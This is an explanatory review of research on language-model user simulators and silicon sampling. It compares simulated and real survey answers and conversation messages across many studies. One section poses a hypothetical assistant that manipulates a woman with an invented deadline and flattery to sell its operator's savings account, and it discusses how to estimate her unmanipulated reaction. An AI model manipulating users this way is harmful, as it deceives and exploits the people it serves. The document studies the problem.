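# How closely language-model user simulators match real people in conversation

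## What a simulated user is and what it has to get right

A simulated user is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation, or that answers a survey as a person would. A language model generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Familiar ones, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained further to help users. Developers need to test these assistants in conversation, but recruiting people is slow and expensive, so they often have a second language model play the user. Survey researchers do something similar, called silicon sampling, when they give a model descriptions of people and use its answers in place of real respondents' answers.

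A simulated user stands in for a person but may not resemble one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) complain in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* that researchers often take the resemblance for granted. It has several parts: the opinions a simulated user starts with, what it says, how it reacts to the assistant, and any change in its beliefs or preferences by the end of the conversation. A model can be close to people on one of these and far off on another. A harder problem is whether a simulator can estimate how a user would have reacted if nobody had manipulated them.

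### From an instruction to a reply

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents by having GPT-4 play the customer. The model receives a written instruction before the conversation starts. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money. She is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The instruction contains both a goal and a persona, a description of the person the model is to play. Some personas give little more than age, sex and politics, while others include all of a real person's answers to earlier surveys.

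The model then generates an opening message and the agent replies, perhaps after looking up the order in a database that the simulated customer never sees. The program adds the reply to the chat history, gives the model the instruction and the whole history again, and samples the customer's next message. Because sampling is random, Mei Davis words her request differently from one run to the next. The exchange continues until the model generates an agreed stop signal, and the program then checks whether the agent left the database in the right state.

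Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, write one turn of this loop as

uₜ ∼ π(uₜ | G, Hₜ₋₁, aₜ)

where G is the goal together with the user's profile and rules for communicating, Hₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far, aₜ is the assistant's latest message and uₜ is the user's next one. The symbol π stands for the language model, which turns the other three into a probability for every possible reply. Nothing else carries over between turns. If Mei Davis is losing patience, her impatience exists only in so far as the text up to that point makes an impatient reply more likely. Some designers add an explicit record of the user's state, which the program updates before the model writes anything.

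A simulated user produces a message and sometimes also a rating. Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave their simulators the same questionnaire as their human participants, covering whether the agent had done the task, how efficient it was and whether they would use it again. A simulated survey follows the same procedure in a single turn, where the simulator receives a persona and a question and returns an answer.

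A simulated user reveals little about behaviour that its designer has already fixed. The τ-bench customer stops only once the goal in its instruction has been met, so, as *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out, it cannot decide that it no longer wants what it asked for. Testing with it can show how an agent copes with a determined customer, but it shows very little about how many customers would have given up.

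Simulated users are older than language models. In 2007 Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, described one for a spoken tourist-information service. It had a goal, such as finding the name, address and phone number of a central bar that serves beer, and an agenda, which was a stack of things still to say with the most pressing on top. If the service offered a wine bar, the program put a correction on top of the stack, so the simulated user insisted on beer before moving on to the price. The researchers had no recorded dialogues to learn from, so they set the probabilities by hand. A service trained against this simulator then found a suitable venue in 145 of 160 conversations with 40 real people. This is good evidence that the simulator was useful for training, but weaker evidence that it behaved like a person. Researchers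 usually call such programs "rule-based", but *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) rejects that label for this one because it is probabilistic. Some language-model simulators now use an agenda too. Zheng and colleagues keep the user's pending tasks on a stack because models that have to track a long goal without one drop parts of it. They call the result behavioural fidelity, but they mean fidelity to the assigned goal and rules, not resemblance to real customers, who also forget things.

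### Prompted simulators and user language models

Most simulated users today are prompted simulators, which are ordinary assistant models instructed to act as a user. For example, in *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o that users make typos and tend to be lazy because typing takes effort. They also told it to spread its information over several turns, and not to overdo any of this. The alternative is a user language model, which developers train on the human turns of real conversations so that it writes as users do. Both kinds have to open the conversation, follow up on the assistant's replies, and end it at the right point.

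A good assistant may not make a good simulated user. Developers train assistants to be thorough, clear and accommodating, and people asking for help are often none of these. They type half the request, leave out an important constraint, stick to their original goal when the assistant suggests something else, and leave without saying goodbye. The user also steers the conversation while the assistant adapts, so a model with a strong habit of adapting has to overcome it to play the user.

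Naous and colleagues tested this by having the simulated user ask a multiple-choice question, to which the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. Someone who really wanted to know would be unlikely to give one. GPT-4o, playing the user, offered an answer in about 61% of 2,000 trials, compared with about 6% for UserLM-8b, the researchers' own user language model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its figure is out of date. The smaller GPT-4o-mini offered an answer in only about 20% of trials, which suggests that a more capable assistant is not necessarily better at simulating a user.

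A simulator trained on real users' messages can still resemble people less than a general-purpose model does. In the customer-service tasks of Zhou, Sun and colleagues, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on a 100-point index of resemblance to people, while GPT-4o scored 71.2. Agents also succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with human customers, which the researchers attributed to the small model's difficulty following a complicated role. A simulator needs both to sound like a user and to stick to one particular user's situation, and these seem to be different skills.

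### Three kinds of fidelity

A simulator can resemble people in at least three ways. Individual fidelity is how closely a simulated person matches the particular person being simulated. Distributional fidelity is how closely the spread of simulated responses across a population matches the spread of human responses. Effect fidelity is how closely the simulator matches people in how much the average response changes when the message or the assistant changes.

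In an invented example, four people read an argument, and researchers record how far each person moves on a scale of agreement. A simulation of each person reads the same argument.

| | Real change | Simulated change | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Dev | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The two averages are equal, but the simulations match individuals poorly. The mean absolute error (the average size of the miss, whatever its direction) is 1.0, twice the average change. The argument moved only Dev, whose simulation did not change. The distributions also differ, with one large change among the people and two small ones among the simulations. The variance of the simulated changes is 0.25, a third of the 0.75 for the real changes. This is an example of variance compression, in which simulated responses differ from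 one another less than human responses do.

If the simulated changes had instead been 0, 0, +2 and 0, the spread would match exactly, but the mean absolute error would still be 1.0 because the large change would be Chloe's instead of Dev's. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) make the same point with real survey data in *Item-Mean Surrogates*. Shuffling the predictions among the respondents preserves the averages and the spread but destroys individual fidelity.

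Mean absolute error can also mislead. Predicting a change of 0.5 for all four people would give an error of 0.75, lower than that of the simulations in the table, without using any information about the individuals. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average human answer to a question for everyone was more accurate than using the language model's individual predictions, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. The models included GPT-4.1 and one fine-tuned on 170 social-science experiments. A low error therefore means little until it is compared with the error from predicting the same value for everyone. The correlation between real and simulated changes is more informative, because it shows whether the people who changed more than average have simulations that did too. In the table it is about −0.58, so they do not.

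The table can't show effect fidelity, because an effect is a difference between two conditions and the table covers only one. Suppose the four people would also have moved by 0.5 on average after reading an unrelated text, perhaps because answers drift a little when people are asked the same question twice, while their simulations would not have moved. The argument then had no effect on the people and an effect of 0.5 on the simulations, even though the averages after the argument were identical.

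Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found such a gap when they had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku predict the responses of 59,508 people in 62 countries in an experiment with 11 climate-psychology interventions. The models' errors were 1.07 times those of two simple regression methods when predicting responses, but 2.10 times when predicting the interventions' effects. These are small or older models and newer ones might do better, but the result still shows that accuracy on responses isn't evidence of accuracy on effects. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes the reverse mismatch in operations management experiments, where simulations could reproduce an effect from the original study but often got the spread of responses wrong.

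### The human ceiling

Even a perfect simulator would score below 100% on most of these measures, because people are not perfectly consistent. The fair upper limit for a simulator is the human ceiling, which is how well people match other people, or themselves on a second occasion.

How well a simulator can match an individual is limited by how consistently that person answers the same question. Ahn and colleagues used a survey that repeated some of its questions after about four weeks. In that survey, 61.2% of the variation in how people departed from the average answer was stable, and the rest was noise. If the noise is unrelated to any information the simulator has, no simulator could explain more than 61.2% of that variation.

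Some researchers divide a simulator's accuracy by the human ceiling, the rate at which people repeat their own answers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes simulations, built from in-depth interviews with 1,000 people, that were 85% as accurate at reproducing those people's survey answers as the people themselves were two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their own answers, a simulator at 85% of the ceiling would get 68% of them right. A simulator can score high on this measure and still be poor at telling people apart. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) reports that one set of "digital twins" of survey respondents reached 87.7% of the human ceiling, yet the twins' answers varied much less than people's did, and on new material they correlated with the real answers at only about 0.20. Much of the score presumably came from matching what people in general tend to say.

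For a simulator of a population, the baseline is how closely separate groups of real people match one another. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had three groups of people carry out the same 165 customer-service tasks. Measured against one another, the human groups scored 92.7 on the researchers' index, while the best of 31 simulators, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The simulator therefore fell about 17 points short of the human baseline, rather than the 24 points that separate it from 100. For a simulator of an average effect, the equivalent baseline would come from repeating the experiment with new participants and measuring the difference between the two estimates.

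### The baseline reaction

A baseline reaction is how a user would respond to an assistant that does not try to manipulate them. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her choose a savings account, and it invents a deadline and flatters her until she wants the account its operator is trying to sell. Her baseline reaction is what she would have said and wanted if the assistant had honestly set out the terms.

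Nobody can observe how she would have reacted to an honest assistant, because she talked to the manipulative one. If she talked to an honest assistant afterwards, she would already have heard about the deadline and might still believe in it. She could be asked what she would otherwise have chosen, but the manipulation may have altered her judgement. A questionnaire from before the conversation, if one exists, records her initial views but not how she would have reacted. An experiment can randomly assign other people to an honest assistant, and their average reaction is a sound estimate for the group, but it doesn't show what this woman would have done.

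A simulated user might get around the problem, since it can talk to the honest assistant from any starting point, any number of times. Path-specific objectives, a proposal for training assistants so that they gain nothing by manipulating the user, would need estimates of this kind. The evidence in the following sections is judged against this use, which is demanding. Estimates for one user require individual fidelity, estimates of how far manipulation shifted people on average require effect fidelity, and estimates of how many people would have resisted require the right distribution.

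It is also hard to check whether a simulated user reacts as the real person would. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, had a milder form of this problem when they replayed real work sessions with new agents. The new agents acted differently from the original ones, so the recordings no longer contained the right reply at every turn. The researchers could still check whether the simulated user kept the original person's goals, constraints and manner, but these are only indirect evidence of a faithful reaction.

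One of the faults they planted could also arise in the savings account case. They altered users' profiles so that annoyance with the original agent became a lasting trait, to keep the simulated user critical even when the new agent did everything right. Similarly, a persona drawn from the woman's conversation with the manipulative assistant could record her wish for the account as one of her own preferences. The simulation would then carry the manipulation into the honest conversation, so the persona would have to be based on information from before she met the manipulative assistant.

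## Starting opinions: evidence from simulated survey respondents

A simulated user needs opinions before the conversation starts. In a persuasion experiment, for example, if a simulated person's initial stance is wrong, any later change is hard to interpret. Surveys provide the best evidence on these starting opinions, because thousands of real people have already answered the questions that researchers ask the model.

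### From personas to a population estimate

Silicon sampling usually begins with a real survey. The researcher turns one respondent's recorded characteristics into a short persona, such as a married 45-year-old nurse with two children, and sends it to the model with a question and its answer options. The model returns one answer. The researcher repeats this for every persona and question, starting a new session each time. The population estimate comes from counting the answers, so if 580 of 1,000 simulated respondents agree with a statement, the estimate is 58%.

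Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, call this "slow" sampling and found it in 66 of the 75 preprints they reviewed. In "fast" sampling, the model receives the persona with the whole questionnaire and returns all the answers in one call.

The personas come from a survey because the text that a model learned from does not represent the population evenly. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced the method with a correction for this. For an election, it amounts to

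P(V) = Σ P(V | b) · P(b)

where the sum runs over every kind of person b, P(b) is that kind's share of the population, and P(V | b) is the probability that such a person votes for a given candidate. The survey supplies P(b), so an excess of young liberals in the training text no longer skews the total. The model still has to supply P(V | b). If its probabilities for older churchgoers are wrong, a perfectly representative set of personas will reproduce the error.

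### The original claim and the first objections

Argyle and colleagues tested GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, against the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. They wrote each respondent's race, age, party, ideology and several other characteristics as a first-person backstory ending with "In 2016, I voted for", then recorded how probable each candidate's name was to come next. The average probability of a Republican vote was within 1.3 percentage points of the share of respondents who voted Republican in 2012, within 4.5 points in 2016 and within 6.0 points in 2020. When the researchers counted the more probable candidate as the simulated vote, it matched the respondent's reported vote in 85% to 89% of cases.

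However, the persona often nearly contained the answer. Agreement was 97% for people who identified strongly with a party, but only 53% to 62% for pure independents, where guessing would get about half right. Although Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find independents hard to predict, a simulation would be most informative about these people.

In another test, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Human judges thought that people had written 61.2% of its lists, compared with 61.7% of the lists people had actually written. The researchers called this kind of correspondence "algorithmic fidelity". They claimed it only at the level of groups, which is distributional fidelity, and did not expect each simulated respondent to match the real one.

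*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) summarises two of the best-known objections to simulated respondents. Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that the opinions of models trained on human feedback were closest to those of wealthier, educated and liberal Americans. Bisbee and colleagues found in 2024 that simulated answers varied too little, shifted with the wording of the prompt, and differed from real answers in how people's characteristics related to their opinions. Adding party and ideology to the persona reduced the error, but other demographic facts then contributed little.

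In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner had models fill in a US census questionnaire. A classifier could tell the results from real census data with very high accuracy for every model they tried. This is compatible with Argyle and colleagues' result, because they had given GPT-3 much more information by conditioning it on real respondents. All of these studies used models that are now several generations old.

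### Newer models

Lam and colleagues used a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 people in Singapore who had answered the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They built each persona from 14 characteristics, including age, religion, ethnicity and job. Some of the 27 questions were about immigration, and others were about whether acts such as divorce or tax evasion are ever justifiable. They simulated each respondent 30 times with each method.

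The simulated respondents' average answer to a question missed the real average by 0.40 standard deviations with slow sampling and 0.37 with fast sampling. The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from their average. Lam and colleagues describe this result as moderately faithful. Averaging the answers of four randomly chosen Singaporeans would typically give about the same error, because the average answer of n people typically misses by about 0.8/√n standard deviations.

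The spread of answers was much further off. Simulated respondents varied less than real ones on every question, and their standard deviation was on average only 24% of the human figure with slow sampling and 23% with fast sampling. On eight questions, every simulated respondent gave the same answer. When asked about benefit fraud, for example, they all chose 1 on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), while real people's answers averaged 2.51 with a standard deviation of 2.20. A developer who tested an assistant on these simulated users would never see how it responds to someone who thinks benefit fraud is sometimes justifiable.

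Fast sampling cost half as much and produced similar errors, in the same direction on 24 of the 27 questions. Asking one question at a time therefore doesn't seem to be the problem. Lam and colleagues also examined which opinions went together. On immigration, the associations between simulated answers correlated with those between human answers at only 0.28 with slow sampling and 0.42 with fast sampling. Resampling the real respondents gave a correlation of almost 1. A simulated user could therefore hold several opinions that are plausible individually but that few real people hold together.

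Some of the error may come from a bias towards socially approved answers. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, simulated US survey respondents with GPT-4.1-mini and two Llama 3.1 models. On sensitive subjects, the simulated answers leaned more towards the socially approved option than real people's did. Rewording the questions neutrally and asking how "this respondent" would answer brought two of the three models' answers closer to people's. Most of these improvements varied too much across the ten questions to show that they would extend to other questions.

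Wang tested whether a model simulates the individual person or mainly the person's country. Two small models from 2024, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered 42 questions from the European Social Survey as 685 respondents from each of 30 countries. When Qwen received only a respondent's gender, age and birth year, the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the name of the country raised it to 0.52. A full profile of 20 characteristics, including education, income and politics, gave only 0.44. Naming the wrong country made the results worse than naming none.

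Within each country, the simulations barely distinguished one person from another. The median correlation between simulated and real answers was at most 0.028, while a simple regression on five demographic facts reached 0.210. Wang repeated the run and found that about 95% of the variation within countries was random. The country averages were not especially useful either. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen's error was 0.180, while averaging the real answers from neighbouring countries gave an error of 0.056.

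The answer format also mattered. Qwen ranked the countries backwards on 11 questions, and in 10 of these a low number meant strong agreement. For most questions, Wang had given the model only the range of numbers. Stating in words what the two ends meant largely removed the problem. A misread scale can therefore look like a false opinion, and researchers should rule this out before drawing conclusions about a simulated user's beliefs.

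### Why the variance results disagree

Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, report a result that seems to contradict the Singapore study. They gave three models Taiwanese voters' answers to 28 survey questions and had them predict each voter's answers to 14 others. For comparison, they trained a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, on other voters' answers. Two of the three models made more varied predictions than the forest did. Ku and colleagues conclude that variance compression is partly a feature of the prediction task rather than a fault peculiar to language models.

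*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, by Park, Zou and colleagues, provides further figures. The study first appeared in 2024, and its revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5. All four studies report the ratio of the standard deviation of simulated answers to that of human answers, so a value of 1 means equal spread.

| Study | Model | Information about each person | Simulated spread ÷ human spread |
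|---|---|---|---|
| Lam and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 14 demographic facts | 0.24 (slow), 0.23 (fast) |
| Wang | Qwen 2.5 7B | 20 demographic and political facts | 0.57–0.61 |
| Park and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | Demographics | 0.70 |
| Park and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | Long interview and survey answers | 0.87 |
| Ku and colleagues | gpt-oss 120B | 5 demographic facts and 28 survey answers | 0.85 |
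| Ku and colleagues | Qwen3.5 27B | As above | 0.84 |
| Ku and colleagues | Gemma3 27B | As above | 0.67 |
| Ku and colleagues | Random forest | As above, plus training on other voters | 0.72 |

The amount of information in the prompt probably explains much of the disagreement. A model given only a few demographic facts has little basis for giving two middle-aged married men different answers, whereas 28 of each man's own answers will usually distinguish them. Park and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence, because the ratio rose from 0.70 to 0.87 when they changed the information and kept the model the same. Ku and colleagues' prompts also included how the population overall had answered each question, which revealed part of the spread the models were supposed to reproduce.

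The questions also differ. Many of the Singapore questions concerned serious wrongdoing, and GPT-5.4 gave every simulated respondent the same answer to those. In Taiwan, many concerned parties and politicians, topics on which a voter's other answers predict their views well. Even in Taiwan, the spread of simulated answers fell to between 0.32 and 0.46 of the human spread on a question about having a strong leader who ignores parliament.

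A random forest is also a lenient standard. It gives its best guess for each person, and best guesses vary less than real answers. If 70% of a group agree with a statement, the best guess for every member is "agree". That is the right way to forecast each person's answer, but a simulated population should include the 30% who disagree. The models' answers still varied less than real voters' answers on average.

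Simulated answers can vary as much as real ones and still be inaccurate. One survey question asked Taiwanese voters to place themselves on an 11-point scale from independence to unification with China. The answers from gpt-oss and Qwen3.5 varied more than the voters' own, but the three models matched the voters' exact answers only 23% of the time on average, compared with 56% for the random forest.

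### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Silicon sampling relies on the assumption that each call is a random draw. If 70% of people who fit a persona would agree with a statement, then about 70 of 100 calls with that persona should return "agree". Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this assumption with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They told it to output A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it returned A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, it gave the correct 70/30 split.

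To see the effect on a population estimate, suppose a town of 1,000 residents, half of them under 40, is considering a new tram line. Suppose also that the model describes opinion in each age group exactly right, but when it plays one resident, it always gives the more common answer in that resident's age group.

| | Real support | One answer per persona | Asking for the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
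| Under 40 (500 people) | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| 40 and over (500 people) | 55% | 100% | 55% |
| Whole town | 62.5% | 100% | 62.5% |

Adding more personas from the same two groups would not help. Estimates of change also become unreliable. If support among the older residents fell from 55% to 45%, real support in the town would drop by 5 points, while simulated support would drop from 100% to 50%. If support among the younger residents fell from 70% to 60% instead, real support would also drop by 5 points, but simulated support would stay at 100%.

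The first of these changes also shows that collapse to one answer within each group does not always reduce the overall spread. If every younger resident is in favour and every older one is against, the simulated town is as divided as it could be, even though everyone agrees with their own age group. This may explain how GPT-4o can return the same answer repeatedly for one persona and yet, as Park and colleagues found, show little variance compression across a sample of people described only by their demographics. Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, showed more compression.

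Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, does not solve the problem. In some of the tests by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o's preferred option was more than a million times as probable as the next one. Getting a 70/30 split from such a gap would require a temperature of about 17, but the maximum available is 2.

Jang and colleagues link the collapse to instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and give good answers. They measured error as the share of answers that would have to change to produce the correct distribution. For OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from every training stage, the error was 0.24 before instruction tuning and rose to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 in successive stages. The error of Qwen 2.5 was 0.20 before instruction tuning and 0.54 after it, but only 0.17 in a version given extra training without instructions.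 A plausible reason is that instruction tuning rewards a model for its single best answer, which encourages it to repeat that answer. Instruction tuning does not seem to be the only cause, since the untuned models also failed on the harder distributions. These comparisons used models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, though larger instruction-tuned models showed the same collapse.

The founding study largely avoided the problem. It used GPT-3, which had not gone through instruction tuning, and for the voting results Argyle and colleagues read the model's probabilities directly instead of drawing one answer per person. Some researchers later copied the procedure with modern assistant models and counted single answers. These differences may partly explain why their results were less encouraging.

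Jang and colleagues also tried both approaches on 100 questions from real US surveys. With 100 personas and one answer from each, GPT-4o's error was 0.46, meaning almost half of the answers would have to change to match the real distribution. Personas that matched the actual respondents did no better, with an error of 0.48. Asking GPT-4o for the population's distribution in a single call, without personas, reduced the error to 0.22. This approach was also more accurate than using personas on the 25 questions where the model's descriptions were worst.

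Asking for the distribution is therefore the better way to estimate what a population thinks, but it doesn't produce a simulated user, because an assistant can't hold a conversation with a set of percentages. To get individual answers, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt, which reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36. The model could also describe how people with a given persona would answer, and a random-number generator could then pick one of the answers. This would restore variety, but picking each opinion separately could still produce a combination that few real people hold.

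### Simulations built from interviews

Park and colleagues make the strongest case for simulated respondents, because they tested whether a simulation can match a particular person. They recruited 1,052 US adults, and an AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each one about their life story and views on society. The participants then completed the General Social Survey, which covers topics such as politics, religion and family, along with a personality questionnaire and several economic games for real money. They answered everything again two weeks later, and their consistency with their earlier answers served as a human ceiling for the simulation's accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 received some of this information about each person and predicted answers the researchers had withheld.

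| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy on the General Social Survey |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulations given both the interview and the survey answers reached 92% of the human ceiling, but giving everyone the most common answer reaches 75% of it. It is more informative to measure how much of the gap between that baseline and the ceiling a simulation closes. Demographics close about 5% of the gap, an interview closes half, and the interview and survey answers together close two thirds. The simulations built from these richer sources do capture differences between individuals, and far better than the demographic personas Wang tested, although the two studies used very different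 models.

The model might simply have found the answers in the transcripts. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped substantially with the interview, but estimate that the transcripts still stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring it in about four in ten. This is a limited objection for user simulation, since a simulator is supposed to use what a person has said. But some of the accuracy may depend on this overlap, so it will probably be lower on subjects that never came up.

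The interviews also help keep simulations from reproducing a stereotype. With demographics alone, the simulated answers agreed more often with those of a generic simulation, which had no information about the person (75%), than with the person's own (61%). With interviews and survey answers, they agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%). Even the best-informed simulations still combined opinions more predictably than real people do. The average strength of the correlation between two answers fell from 0.36 to 0.21, but it was only 0.12 among the participants.

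The economic games are a bigger problem for simulating behaviour. Participants made choices such as how much money to share with a stranger or whether to cooperate with a partner. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers, compared with 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. The two-hour interviews helped the model predict people's stated opinions, but not their choices when money was at stake. A user's reaction to an assistant involves both opinion and behaviour, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit would carry over to simulating users.

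Collecting this information also takes money and time. Participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, and few users of an assistant would sit through a two-hour interview first. A shorter interview might be enough, because accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers removed 80% of each transcript at random. The interview could also take place before the person met a manipulative assistant, which would be necessary to estimate their baseline reaction.

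### The general defence of social simulation

Anthis and colleagues defend the wider practice of simulating people with language models in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025). They reviewed studies that compared models with human participants and identified five problems: too little diversity, systematic bias, sycophancy (answers that please the user), poor generalisation to new settings, and what they call alienness. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) explains alienness as output that looks accurate but does not reflect the social processes behind it. Anthis and colleagues think all five problems are tractable and suggest remedies.

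Later evidence supports some of this optimism. Interviews were proposed as a way to increase diversity, and those conducted by Park and colleagues did bring the spread of answers closer to the human one. Reducing the influence of instruction tuning was proposed as a remedy for sycophancy, and experiments by Jang and colleagues suggest that it could also increase diversity. This has a drawback, however, because a simulated user has to follow the instruction to play a certain person.

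Alienness and generalisation look harder. Qwen 2.5 ranked European countries moderately well, but most of that success came from the name of the country. A researcher who saw only the ranking result might conclude that the model could simulate Europeans. Wang could discover the weakness only because the real respondents' answers were available. Researchers have most reason to use simulation where no such answers exist, and there they would not notice the same weakness. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) therefore asks researchers to limit their claims to what a simulation can support, and warns that simulated populations with too little variety may leave out marginalised groups.

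Anthis and colleagues recommend only cautious, exploratory use for now, such as in pilot studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives. This is reasonable, and the evidence from 2026 does little to undermine it. Mistakes in a pilot study are tolerable because a later study with real people usually exposes them, but there is no such check on an estimate of what one manipulated user would otherwise have thought.

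## What simulated users say in open conversation

A simulated user's opinions reach the assistant only through the user's messages. A simulator can start with the right opinions and still be a poor stand-in for a person if it writes messages that people wouldn't. Researchers can check for this by comparing its messages with real ones, such as those in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations between people and ChatGPT.

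### Predicting a person's next message

In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) made an early large comparison of simulated and real user messages. They gave a model a person's first message from WildChat and the chatbot's reply, and had it write the person's second message or indicate that the person would not have replied. WildChat records what the person really did next, so they compared the model's output with that. They tested nine open models from 2024, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large, using 50 prompts written by 12 people. Four prompts often failed to produce usable output, and the other 46 yielded 828,000 simulated messages from 2,000 English conversations.

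The comparison used 21 measures of wording, grammar, meaning and style. For most of them, the researchers calculated a correlation across conversations. A high correlation for length, for example, means that the model wrote longer messages in the conversations where the real person did. The simulated messages matched the real ones best in meaning and worst in grammar. The nine models differed little, and the choice of prompt made more difference, mainly to wording and grammar.

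Twelve of the researchers also tried the task. They did better than the models on grammar but about the same on wording, meaning and style. The low correlations therefore don't show that models are worse than people at guessing what a stranger will type next. Two messages probably don't contain enough information for anyone to guess well. But this human baseline is imprecise because it covers only 293 conversations.

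Ivey and colleagues then simulated 100,000 conversations to find out when the models did better. Simulated messages were closer to the real ones when the person's first message was long, polite and free of typing errors, as the models' own writing tends to be. They were also closer when the person asked for a story than when the person asked about programming. The models seem to have matched the people who already wrote like them, which is a problem for simulating a varied population. The pattern was broadly similar in 10,000 Chinese and 10,000 Russian conversations.

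A correlation can't reveal a constant bias. If every simulated message were five times as long as the real one, the correlation for length would still be perfect. Finding that kind of error requires comparing averages.

### Length, tone and requests

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports such averages. In the study, 146 people used an assistant to plan trips, meals, gifts and how to learn a new skill, which produced 2,124 conversations. Prompted simulators with 85 personas held 1,856 conversations about the same kinds of task. GPT-4o classified most aspects of the users' behaviour, and its labels agreed with manual checks at least 89% of the time.

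| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (words or parts of words) per user message | 37 | 178 |
| Turns per conversation | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Polite tone | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| Formal language throughout | 49.8% | 77.9% |
| Only positive feedback | 25.1% | 99.6% |
| No feedback | 71.7% | 0.3% |
| Promised to follow the advice | 13.6% | 95.6% |

The simulated users wrote messages almost five times as long as people's. Nearly all of them were polite, whereas people were mostly neutral and hardly ever rude. People also adapted their language to the task, writing informally in 72% of conversations about travel but only 28% of those about learning a skill. The simulated users were mostly formal in both.

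The extra length reflects how simulated users ask for help. In most of the tasks, they were more likely to request a complete plan at the start, while people more often built one up step by step. Zhou and colleagues found similar front-loading in their customer-service tests, with simulated users revealing most of what they wanted in the first turn. People's later questions also depended more on what the assistant had just written, averaging 3.44 on a five-point scale compared with 3.12 for simulated users.

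Simulated users' follow-up questions differed most from people's when the task was to choose a gift. In 55% of these conversations, the simulated user looked over the options without examining any in detail, compared with only 6% of people's conversations. In the other three tasks, both groups nearly always started with an overall plan and then went into detail. People's questions were slightly more specific on average, but not when they were planning to learn a skill. Wang and colleagues suggest that someone who knows nothing about a skill struggles to ask a precise question about it. The simulated users didn't have this difficulty, presumably because the underlying model already contains a good deal of information about the skill, such as programming, which a simulator playing a beginner has to avoid using.

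These differences affect which problems a test can uncover. If simulated users never ask for links, testers won't discover that the assistant makes links up. Real people asked for things like specific weather forecasts and links to learning materials, and their conversations contained more "hallucinations", or false statements by the assistant, than simulated ones. Part of that gap may come from the method, since people flagged false statements in their own conversations while outside annotators checked the simulated ones.

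### Feedback and repetition

In the planning tasks, simulated users praised the assistant in nearly every conversation, so their comments were almost useless as a measure of how well it was doing. Only one of the 1,856 simulated conversations included any criticism. Real people criticised the assistant in just 3.3% of their conversations, so the lack of complaints is fairly realistic. The constant praise is unrealistic, because people usually moved on to their next request without comment.

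The simulated users also gave generous ratings. They gave the highest of three scores for practicality in 99.7% of conversations, compared with 59% for real people. Outside annotators gave the highest score to 83% of the simulated conversations. The assistant's advice may have been better in the simulated conversations, but the simulated users still overrated it.

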